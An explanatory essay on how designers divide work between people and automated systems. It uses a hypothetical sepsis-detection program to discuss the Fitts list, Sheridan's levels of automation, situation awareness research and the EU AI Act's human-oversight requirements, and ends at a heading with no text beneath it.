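# Models of human thinking for deciding what people should do in automated systems

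## What a model of thinking must tell a system designer

Function allocation is the part of system design in which designers decide which functions people perform, which machines perform and which they share. It goes back at least to 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. For a long time, machines did simple jobs such as holding a heading, keeping a temperature steady or sounding an alarm, and people did most of the thinking. Machines can now monitor a process, diagnose faults, recommend a remedy and apply it themselves, so the designer has to work out what the person should do.

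A common answer to the question of what people should do in automated systems is that they should supervise. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the name supervisory control to arrangements in which a person hands tasks to one or more automatic systems and oversees them, while the systems ideally finish the work without help. But supervising is itself a kind of thinking, possibly a difficult one, and a designer can't tell from the word alone what the supervisor must know, notice or work out.

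### A sepsis alarm that could also prescribe

A hypothetical hospital uses software to help detect and treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, and its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. The software reads every patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes, and flags patients who may have sepsis. It then offers a diagnosis, including the likely source of the infection, and proposes an antibiotic and a dose. If the hospital allows it, the software could also send the order to the pharmacy. A nurse cares for the patient throughout the shift, a doctor covers several wards at night, and a pharmacist checks orders.

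The hospital could stop the software after any of these steps. If it only flags a problem, the doctor examines the patient and works out the cause. If it also diagnoses, the doctor has to judge the software's diagnosis. If it also proposes a drug, the doctor may only have to press a button marked "approve". If it also places the orders, the doctor has to notice the one wrong order in a night's worth of right ones. The doctor does less each time, but the remaining work does not necessarily get easier.

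Suppose a designer has software diagnose a patient and a doctor choose the treatment. Whether anything is lost depends on how people think. If diagnosis and choice of treatment are separate steps, and a finished result passes from one to the next, nothing is lost. But if doctors come to understand a patient while diagnosing, the doctor now chooses a drug with less understanding than before. And if an experienced nurse recognises sepsis at a glance, a screen that leads the nurse through separate steps could get in the way. A designer who separates diagnosis from choice has assumed, knowingly or not, that one of these accounts of thinking is right.

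The division of work also determines which errors people can catch. Some patients with sepsis will never trigger a flag. Even a well-designed approval button won't help them unless somebody has the job of checking patients the software didn't flag.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

If every allocation assumes a model of thinking, designers might as well choose the model openly. Robert Taylor, writing for a NATO symposium in 2002, explained why this is difficult. The field wanted a usable framework of cognition, but the existing ones were "legion". A framework of cognition is a set of concepts for describing thinking, such as stages, levels of control or abilities, and it may or may not yield predictions. Taylor sorted the frameworks into two classes and used the idea that control has layers, but there were still many frameworks to choose from.

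Researchers keep proposing new models. In a recent paper on defence systems, Norlander arranges sensors, processors, effectors and support into a "Joint Cognitive System-of-Systems". This is a larger version of the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines count as one unit that controls a process. The paper also uses a "5E framework" to describe situated cognition, which is roughly the idea that thinking depends on its surroundings.

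There are so many frameworks partly because the subject is loosely defined. Taylor's working definition of cognition was thinking, conceiving and reasoning. "Thinking" is nearly a synonym for cognition. "Conceiving" covers forming an idea of what might be wrong with a patient, and "reasoning" covers getting from the evidence to a conclusion. Whether the definition includes a nurse's sense that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, or the practised movements of setting up a drip, is less clear, though both matter on a ward. The definition also isn't limited to human brains. Its breadth is convenient for a symposium that has to discuss people and machines together, but it rules out hardly any frameworks.

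A designer can ask whether a framework describes what people did or predicts what they will do. A descriptive framework supplies words for what happened, such as that the nurse recognised a pattern or the doctor followed a rule. These words can be accurate and useful in training or in an accident inquiry, yet still fit whatever else the nurse and doctor might have done. A predictive model has implications that can be tested. For example, it might imply that doctors who receive a ready-made diagnosis will miss more wrong diagnoses than doctors who make their own, and a trial could show this to be false. Explaining the known problems of an existing system is a weaker test, because the person applying the framework already knows which problems to look for.

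Even a perfect prediction of how people will perform does not settle who should do what, because the designer must also judge how bad each kind of error is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. In one design, the software only flags patients and doctors diagnose them; the doctors miss 10 cases and treat 60 patients needlessly. In another, doctors approve or reject the software's diagnosis; they miss 6 cases and treat 120 patients needlessly. The second design avoids 4 missed cases but adds 60 needless treatments, or 15 for each missed case avoided. Which design is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and no model of thinking can determine that.

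Some prescriptions are made without predicting how people will perform. For example, there may be good moral or legal reasons for the rule "A human must make the final decision", but we can't infer from it whether the human will decide well.

### What European law requires of an overseer

In the European Union this is becoming a legal matter as well as a practical one. Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what a system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

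- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this is mental work, and the list assumes a lot about the mind. A doctor can sensibly override a diagnosis only if they have an independent reason to doubt it. The clause on automation bias is useful only if people who know about the bias can resist it, which experiments can test. Stopping a robot arm may well leave everyone safe, but stopping the sepsis software is safe only if a doctor is ready to take over the diagnosis, because the patient still needs treatment.

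Article 14 hardly allocates functions. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For everything else, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider (the company that supplies the system) identifies the oversight measures and either builds them in or leaves them for the deployer (here, the hospital) to carry out.

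*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that its awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The point about enforcement seems right, because a doctor could define automation bias and still approve every order at four in the morning, and it is unclear what an inspector would measure to tell that doctor from a vigilant one. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, makes a broader complaint in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Walter adds that people do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how the system reached them.

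None of this binds the maker of a sepsis system yet. Software that is itself a medical device and must pass a third-party assessment counts as high-risk, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, and a system that diagnoses sepsis and proposes drugs would very probably qualify. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A type of system lawfully on the market before the cut-off can stay on sale without new obligations unless its design changes significantly.

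The official reasons for the delay include late technical standards, most of which are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as in development. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels mainly gained time.

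For medical devices, even the 2028 date is provisional. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving device law into a different section of the Act's first annex. Very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to devices, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Omnibus made that move for machinery but not for devices. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, expected the revision of device law to become the main forum for the dispute (*AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). Parliament was due to vote on that revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Even if devices are moved, designers may still have to address human oversight. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the product laws in that other section are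 expected to eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover human oversight among other things.

### Five questions to ask of any model

A provider therefore has to decide what kinds of thinking overseers need to be able to do. Dozens of frameworks could guide that decision, and five questions help to sort them.

A designer needs to know what unit a model describes, which may be a single step of thinking, one person's mind, a task, or a whole group of people and machines. On the sepsis ward, the nurse may assume that the doctor has seen the flag while the doctor assumes that the nurse is dealing with it. A model of the doctor's mind cannot represent this failure. A model of the whole ward can represent it easily, but may not show clearly who knew what. Article 14 concerns the particular people responsible for oversight, so a model that doesn't describe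 individuals will be awkward to use for showing compliance.

Designers need a model they can use before the system exists, because they decide how to divide the work early, while changes are still easy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to identify oversight measures before they put a system on the market. Observing nurses and doctors shows in detail how they work now, but new software changes that work. For example, nurses who check on restless patients because nobody else will may stop once a machine monitors those patients. A model that works only with recordings of the finished system in use comes too late for these early decisions, though it may still be valuable for the next version.

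*Do designers and users share the model's vocabulary?* A designer may display "sepsis 0.8" to mean that about 80 of 100 such patients have sepsis, but a tired doctor could read it as a measure of how ill this patient is. A model's terms can cause the same problem. If a designer writes that "the user performs situation assessment", a nurse is unlikely to be able to object that this omits the conversation with the patient's family, which is how staff learned that the patient was confused. Plain terms let users correct the model before anyone builds on it, but they may be less exact. A model can reasonably use less familiar, more precise terms if someone translates them for users.

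A model should predict something measurable. On the ward, that could be the time from first signs to first dose, or the share of the software's wrong diagnoses that doctors catch. "The doctor will be out of the loop" becomes a prediction only when somebody says what the doctor will then fail to do, and how often. Predicting the direction of an effect without its size is enough to choose between two screens, but not to settle a trade-off like the one above, where the answer depended on 4 cases against 60. Some possible result should also count against the model. If doctors who catch an error and doctors who miss it both confirm the model, it gives the designer no reason to prefer one design to another.

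A designer needs to know whether a model still applies when the machine does the reasoning. Many of the models date from cockpits and control rooms where automation measured and regulated, and people worked out what was going on. When software gives a diagnosis with its reasons, the night doctor must instead judge an argument, perhaps a fluent one, about a patient the doctor has not yet examined. A model can fail here because it doesn't cover weighing somebody else's reasoning, or because it assigns a kind of thinking to people on the assumption that machines can't do it, when machines now do it well. If the software usually diagnoses better than the doctor, asking the doctor to repeat its reasoning may add little. The nurse might contribute more, because the nurse can see the patient and the software has only what somebody has entered in the record.

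## Comparing the models by argument

A designer can answer some of these questions without an experiment. A close reading can show that a model contradicts itself, or that it has no concept for something that happens on a ward, such as a nurse and a doctor each leaving a flag for the other to handle. It cannot show how many wrong diagnoses a night doctor will miss. Even so, researchers have relied on argument alone in much of the dispute over function allocation, a good part of which concerns the list that Fitts and colleagues published in 1951.

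### Eleven statements from 1951

Fitts edited an 84-page report on air navigation and traffic control, which had nine other authors. One chapter contains eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day did better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. In substance, they are:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
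|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting fast to control signals, and exerting great force in a smooth, exact way |
| recognising patterns in what they see or hear | routine work that repeats itself |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| keeping a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | reasoning deductively, including calculation |
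| reasoning inductively | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Inductive reasoning goes from cases to a general conclusion. A doctor who has treated many septic patients comes to suspect sepsis in anyone with a fast pulse and sudden confusion. Deductive reasoning works out what must follow from given premises, as when a doctor calculates a dose from a patient's weight. Taylor's 2002 paper reprints the list but mistakenly has people reasoning deductively.

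Fitts and colleagues limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Later writers called the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many engineers treated it as settled. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

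A designer can divide work between people and machines on any of three principles. The first is to automate everything a machine can do and leave people the rest. The doctor on the sepsis ward would then receive only the patients the software could not diagnose, without having followed them earlier. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. The second is to compare abilities and give each function to whichever performs it better, which is how a literal reader would apply the Fitts list. The third is to support what people already do well. The software might show the doctor which of a patient's signs changed overnight, and in what order, without offering a diagnosis.

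The first two principles converge as machines improve. In 1951, comparing abilities meant assigning calculation to machines and diagnosis to people. If software becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, a designer who compares abilities will assign it that task too, and will end up with the same plan as a designer who automates everything possible.

### The substitution objection

Nehemiah Jordan, an early critic, wrote in a 1963 paper that de Winter and Dodou quote that the facts in such lists were "all correct", but he objected to designers using them to compare people with machines. To compare a doctor with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, which in practice are terms that suit machines. Once somebody has described a human function that exactly, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it, and then, in Jordan's words, "we do not really need him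 any more". Fitts had seen the problem too. He wrote in 1962 that if we cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows our ignorance of basic psychology.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, made a more practical objection. When a machine takes over a task, the work left to people changes, and they have to adapt their skills and routines. A designer therefore cannot swap a machine's ability for a person's and expect everything else to stay the same. They concluded that refining the lists would not help, and that the more pressing question was how to make people and machines "get along together".

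Suppose that software diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly and that doctors working alone diagnose 85 correctly. A designer who compares these results would have the software diagnose and doctors check its work. If doctors caught errors as reliably as they diagnose alone, they would catch more than four of the software's five errors on average. But the doctors who got 85 right examined the patients and formed their own views. Doctors who start from the software's diagnosis might catch only one of the five. The designer can't tell from the two accuracy rates which will happen.

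Some observational evidence supports the objection. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study in which Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to prepare the equipment before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, chose which channels to display and called up the right window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to set it up each time. A designer who compared how well people and machines display blood pressure would not have anticipated this setup work. A saved setting might have removed it, though, so the study shows that new equipment can add work, but not how often better design could prevent this.

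Hollnagel and Dekker also give a general reason to expect extra work of this kind. They describe a machine as a finite automaton with a set of inputs W, a set of outputs O, a set of internal states S and two rules. Given the current state and an input, λ: S × W → S gives the next state and δ: S × W → O gives an output. Neither rule covers anything outside W, so people have to put what they know into a form that the machine accepts. A nurse's impression that a patient looks worse has to become a number, a ticked box or a note. Software that reads free text has a far larger W than an old control panel, which weakens the argument, but W still excludes an impression that nobody types in.

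Hollnagel and Dekker's wider claim is harder to assess. They hold that human factors, the field that studies how people and their equipment fit together, has treated people as unreliable components since Fitts. They see people's variability as an asset because it fills the gap between how designers imagine work and how people do it. The charge is partly unfair to Fitts, since the foreword to the 1951 report warned against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour, as de Winter and Dodou point out. The claim that no system could function without variability is also difficult to test. Hollnagel and Dekker can count a doctor's improvisation as useful variability if it saves a patient and, if it harms one, reply that variability should stay "within acceptable limits". But a designer would need to know those limits in advance.

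### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory. They apply six criteria for appraising models, which they take from cognitive science, and find that the list meets them all:

- Plausibility: the list leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, differences between individuals and much else, but no model can include everything, and better performance is the main reason to automate.
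- Explanatory adequacy: the eleven statements do not contradict one another, and they draw on what psychologists knew in 1951.
- Interpretability: the list has no equations or interconnected parts, and anyone can understand it.
- Simplicity: de Winter and Dodou could find only two simpler formulations, one of them being that people should deal with the "big picture" and computers with the details.
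- Descriptive adequacy: in real systems, machines mostly gather data and run automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide.
- Generalisability: the list covers both physical and mental functions, and in 2011 it still seemed to hold broadly after sixty years.

The list is interpretable and simple, as readers can judge for themselves. Its descriptive adequacy is an empirical claim, which de Winter and Dodou support with other researchers' general remarks about how engineers usually automate, without counting actual systems. The list may also have partly caused the match. If designers have used it more than any other technique, many systems would resemble it whether or not it is right.

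More importantly, the defence changes the list's purpose. De Winter and Dodou write that, as a theory, the list is meant to explain or predict allocation decisions that designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. But Dekker and Woods were objecting to its use as a guide. A theory of what designers usually automate could be accurate even if the people supervising the results did badly. De Winter and Dodou also write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated", which sounds like advice to designers and is fully open to the substitution objection.

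They reply that the critics' theories, which put cooperation first, do not specify whether to automate a function and are hard to test against data. The complaint is fair, because the hospital has to decide whether the software may send orders to the pharmacy, and advice to make people and machines work well together doesn't settle that. But the critics' lack of a usable method does not make a comparison of abilities any better at predicting how the doctor will perform.

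De Winter and Dodou also show that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. Fitts and colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when the machines break down. They warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill at manual flying, and they recommended giving people active tasks to keep them alert and aware of the situation. They also distinguished four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to human control with good data displays. But de Winter and Dodou acknowledge that none of this appears in the list itself. A designer who uses only the list therefore misses the warnings, which is close to Dekker and Woods's complaint. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

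The defence against Jordan's argument has weakened the most over time. De Winter and Dodou call that argument fallacious because the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively. They noted that machine learning had changed that by 2011, but maintained that people still kept track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Software that diagnoses patients from their records now does at least the first two. The human column was largely a list of what engineers could not yet build, much as Fitts suggested in 1962.

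The substitution objection still holds, but abilities matter too. Nobody can watch the pulses of 300 patients at once, so a designer can give that job to a machine without a theory of cooperation. Comparing abilities rules out some allocations. For the others, the designer still has to find out how well people will do the work left to them.

### Models with and without a setting

If the work left to people depends on its context, a model of thinking may have to include that context. Taylor divides frameworks into structural models, which are free of context, and pragmatic models, which describe thinking in context.

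Structural models describe steps of thinking that are meant to apply to any task. The simplest has three steps: perceive, decide and act. The four-stage model, which many automation researchers use, is similar but more detailed. Another structural model is the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force pilot John Boyd developed from thinking about air combat. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients by interpreting its movements using training and experience, decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the pilot observes again. Boyd thought that a pilot who completes the loop faster than an opponent can leave the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

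A designer can use such a model before building anything. For the sepsis ward, the designer lists what somebody has to observe, interpret, decide and do, and assigns each item to a person or to the software. The loop also captures how a dose of antibiotics changes the signs the nurse will see next, which a plain sequence leaves out.

It is less clear what the loop rules out. An experienced doctor may recognise a familiar pattern of symptoms, start antibiotics at once and work out the source of the infection afterwards. Boyd's fuller diagram allows for this because orientation can guide action directly, without a separate decision. The fuller diagram is probably truer to how people work, but it is also harder to refute because almost any order of events would fit it.

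Pragmatic models start from the circumstances: the time available, the goals, the tools and the other people present. The same doctor may weigh several diagnoses at noon and settle for the first plausible one at four in the morning. A pragmatic model is supposed to explain this difference, which the sequence "perceive, decide, act" has no terms to describe. Models of joint cognitive systems are pragmatic models because they describe people and machines working on a particular process.

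The drawback is that the designer can only imagine the circumstances in which the night shift will use the software, and Hollnagel and Dekker think that work as imagined will always differ from work as done. The designer can still use a pragmatic model to decide what to ask about, such as who else is awake and whom the doctor can phone, but has to get the answers elsewhere.

There is an argument for preferring pragmatic models to the extent that structural models lack concepts for things that affect the result, but it takes data to show whether the extra concepts improve predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the automation researcher David Kaber's suggestion that models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The result is a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what people observe in real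 life. Nobody could have found that discrepancy by reading the models. Jamieson and Skraaning add that Fitts and colleagues recognised the need for a research programme to produce the performance data required for a proper comparison of people and machines.

### Are the concepts scientific?

Some critics doubt the concepts from which researchers build these models. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that their field was prone to using folk models, which are roughly everyday explanations of behaviour without scientific standing. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into parts that researchers can measure, that no result could prove these models false, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency as an effect of automation.

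Critics have made similar complaints about situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Suppose a doctor approves a wrong order and the hospital's inquiry blames a loss of situation awareness. If the only evidence of the loss is the approval itself, the explanation is circular. *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats John Flach's 1990s warning about such circularity and applies it to a 2010 proposal that links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness.

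In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the folk-model charge. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, supplemented by computer models. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance, which is the argument that matters for circularity. For example, a researcher could stop a simulation before the wrong order arrives and ask the doctor which patients are getting worse. If doctors who answer badly miss no more wrong orders than doctors who answer well, then situation awareness, at least as this test measures it, does not explain the misses. Because the experiment could produce this result, the construct can be refuted.

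Parasuraman and colleagues have the stronger argument about falsifiability, provided that somebody measures the construct separately. An inquiry that infers lost awareness from the accident is still circular. A measurable construct may also explain less than it seems to. A doctor with forty patients may answer questions about awareness badly and miss an incorrect order because of the same heavy workload. In that case, a second doctor might help more than a better display.

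Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. On the ward, this could mean recording whether the doctor opened the laboratory results before approving an order, rather than guessing what the doctor was thinking. But records from an old system help a designer predict performance in a new one only if something connects the two, and constructs such as workload are meant to provide that connection.

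One way to avoid the dispute is to define situation awareness as no more than what a particular test measures. *The danger of losing situation awareness* attributes a suggestion like this to de Winter and objects that, in practice, the constructs are meant to represent something in the world. The objection seems right, because a designer who improves a display to raise awareness expects patients to benefit, not just test scores to rise.

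*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, contends that the criticism tacitly assumes one of several approaches to situation awareness. Its subtitle gives the alternative, that systems rather than people lose situation awareness. On that view, the ward loses awareness when the nurse knows that a patient is confused but nobody who can prescribe finds out. This avoids the complaint about blaming errors on one person's mind. Because approaches differ, two researchers who both report on "situation awareness" may have measured different things, so a designer has to check what each one measured.

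### What 123 papers recommend

The main technical basis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on function allocation dates from 1983, so its staff had a practical reason to look at the whole literature. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…*, reviewed the research published since then. They tested 67 search terms and ran 64 of them in three databases, which gave 8,729 sources after they removed duplicates. They cut these to 2,088 by title and then to 638 by abstract, and ended with 123 after reading the texts and following up references.

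The search has an odd gap because the reviewers did not screen the results for any term that returned more than 1,000, and they name function allocation and levels of automation as examples of such broad topics. To find what this missed, they used the reference lists of the papers they already had, which added 44 sources. They also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a reactor. The 123 papers are probably a fair but incomplete sample of the field outside driving.

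Of these papers, 39% used qualitative methods, 24% used quantitative methods, 27% used both, and 10% fitted none of these categories. The qualitative methods allocate tasks using descriptive criteria, without measurements. Quantitative methods often simulate the work and measure how people perform. In one, a person and a robot assemble a device together. The robot takes on more tasks when the person slows down or makes too many errors, and hands them back when the person recovers. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones (correlation = 0.04, p = 0.61), so this sample shows no sign that the field has moved from description to measurement.

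Few of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed mention the Fitts list explicitly, which is surprising because de Winter and Dodou remark that almost any study of function allocation starts by discussing the 1951 report. Dickerson and colleagues nevertheless find its influence throughout. Nearly all the papers that discuss how to keep people involved would leave decisions to people, and there was similar agreement that machines should do the routine work. The reviewers write early on that comparing humans and machines "may no longer have a role" in future allocation, since machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Yet they conclude that designers can still go by the benefits and limitations of each. These statements can both be true if the list's entries are out of date but the practice of comparing humans and machines is not. However, the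 substitution objection was aimed at that practice.

The papers' agreement that people should decide is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Dickerson and colleagues, many frameworks take this position because machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgment and expertise. Like the 1951 list, that reason depends on what machines could do at the time, and they have since improved a great deal. A designer who wants people to decide now needs a better reason, such as legal responsibility or evidence that people catch errors the machine misses.

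The review does identify a gap in the Fitts list, which has columns for people and machines but none for the functions in a modern reactor that neither performs. When a tube in a steam generator ruptures, the reactor will probably shut down automatically and the operators isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling it. People can still affect this cooling, since a maintenance worker who leaves a bypass valve closed could impair it. But a designer who asks only whether a person or a machine should cool the fuel will overlook the possibility that neither has to. Dickerson and colleagues suggest listing every action first, without assuming who or what should perform it.

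### A clinical framework with billions of combinations

New frameworks continue to appear, and some are large. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes care as an interaction among patient, provider and "ecosystem", which covers the surrounding equipment, information systems, staff and routines. Its clinical world has thirteen dimensions, and it uses eight to specify what an AI system is competent to do: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the provider's role, the task, the AI's authority, whom the AI deals with and where it connects with human reasoning. Although the scheme gives designers another framework to learn, the paper presents it as a way of uniting earlier ones.

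The scheme would be useful for the sepsis software because a developer who followed it would have to state what a trial covered, such as suspected sepsis on a general ward with a doctor approving each order. A claim that the software works would leave out those limits. The hospital could also use the authority dimension to record whether the software may send orders itself.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues go further and claim that validating an AI system in one combination of options provides minimal evidence about how it will perform in another, because the eight dimensions give billions of combinations. The number of combinations cannot establish this. Adding the day of the week as a ninth dimension would multiply that number by seven, but a trial held on Tuesdays would still be informative about how the system performs on Wednesdays.

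They do cite evidence that models perform worse on new data. In analyses of AI for radiology, fewer than 6% of the models tested on outside data kept their original performance. The area under the curve, a measure of how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't, fell by 8% on average. A hospital should therefore expect the software to do somewhat worse than its published results. But a model that loses 8% has kept most of its performance, which is hard to reconcile with "minimal evidence". Those models were presumably still doing the same task, with only the patients and scanners changed. Going from diagnosing sepsis to prescribing for it is a bigger change and may reduce performance much more. The hospital would have to test the software in both roles to find out.

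## Experiments on stages and levels of automation

Researchers compare designs that automate more with designs that automate less to find out how well people do the work that automation leaves them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied a way to tell which design automates more, and many researchers now use it. They offered it as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They also accepted part of the substitution objection, writing that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply take it over.

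### Four stages and ten levels

The model comes from information-processing psychology, which describes the mind as a series of operations between what a person senses and what the person does. Some of the evidence for separate operations came from reaction times. Suppose, with invented figures, that blurring a letter slows people's responses by 30 milliseconds and a harder rule for responding slows them by 50. If both changes together slow people by 80, the psychologist Saul Sternberg argued in 1969, they probably affect different stages. Parasuraman and colleagues reduced the stages to four (sensing, perceiving, deciding and responding) and matched each with something a machine can do:

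- information acquisition: gathering data and sorting or highlighting it
- information analysis: combining the data into an assessment or a forecast
- decision and action selection: choosing what to do, or narrowing the choice
- action implementation: doing it.

Reaction times of about a second can't show that a doctor who spends an hour on a patient goes through the same stages in the same order. The model is better supported as a description of what the machine does.

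On the sepsis ward, the software acquires information when it collects vital signs and laboratory results, and analyses it when it makes a diagnosis. It selects an action when it proposes an antibiotic and a dose, and implements the action when it sends the order to the pharmacy, although a nurse still has to give the drug. The flag is harder to place because it belongs to acquisition if it means "this pulse is unusual" but to analysis if it means "this patient may have sepsis".

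*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), which uses sepsis in children as its main example, recommends choosing the kind of automation separately for each of these activities. It also shows how the stages can overlap. The current criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor has ordered a test for microbes. Software that takes this order as data is using a decision the doctor has already made.

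Within a stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. The usual scale began with Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Robots that could do one-off underwater jobs by themselves did not exist, so Sheridan and Verplank needed to describe arrangements between full manual control and full automation. In the form that later writers usually reprint, the scale has ten levels. Here it is with an antibiotic order as the example:

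| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor chooses a drug and writes the order |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The software lists every antibiotic in stock |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three that suit the likely infection |
| 4 | Suggests one | It names one drug and a dose |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the order when the doctor presses "approve" |
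| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It sends the order after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It sends the order and notifies the doctor |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The doctor can look the order up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | It notifies the doctor only of orders it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | It sends the order, and nobody can cancel it |

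The steps between levels are unequal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list the doctor reads. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the result of doing nothing. If the doctor is busy with another patient, the order stays unsent at level 5 but goes through at level 6. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Degree of automation combines levels with stages. Other things being equal, a system counts as more automated if it has a higher level of automation or reaches a later stage. Automation at a later stage usually adds to automation at the earlier ones. Some designs can't be ranked this way, because nobody has a scale for weighing level against stage. For example, one program might diagnose entirely by itself and leave the choice of drug to the doctor, while another gives only a rough assessment but then proposes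 a few drugs. The second program reaches a later stage, but at a lower level.

### Freezing a simulation to ask what people know

Experimenters usually want to know what people understood as well as how they performed, and many use Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness to study this. The theory has three levels, called perception, understanding and prediction in slides from the National Academies. For example, a doctor on a night shift perceives that a patient's blood pressure has fallen, understands that the fall and the patient's new confusion together suggest sepsis, and predicts that the patient will need intensive care before morning. Each level depends on the one before, but a doctor can have all the readings and still not understand what they mean.

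Endsley measures situation awareness with the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). The researcher runs a realistic simulation and pauses it at moments the participant can't anticipate. The screens go blank, and the participant answers questions such as "What is the blood pressure in bed 7?", "Which patients are getting worse?" and "Who will need a doctor in the next half hour?" The simulation then resumes, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record. If doctors using one design answer an average of 9 out of 12 questions correctly and doctors using another answer 6, the first design has kept them better informed, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

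The method has drawbacks because the pauses interrupt the work and the questions test what people can recall with the screens off. A doctor who doesn't remember a blood pressure but knows where to look it up will score badly, even though they may treat the patient well.

Researchers expect automation to reduce awareness because it puts people "out of the loop". Slides from NASA describe several ways this can happen. People stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, so they don't notice when it goes wrong. They also understand less of what is happening because they no longer choose the actions themselves, and people remember what they produce better than what they are only shown. Over time, they lose the skill to do the job by hand.

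### Eighteen experiments combined

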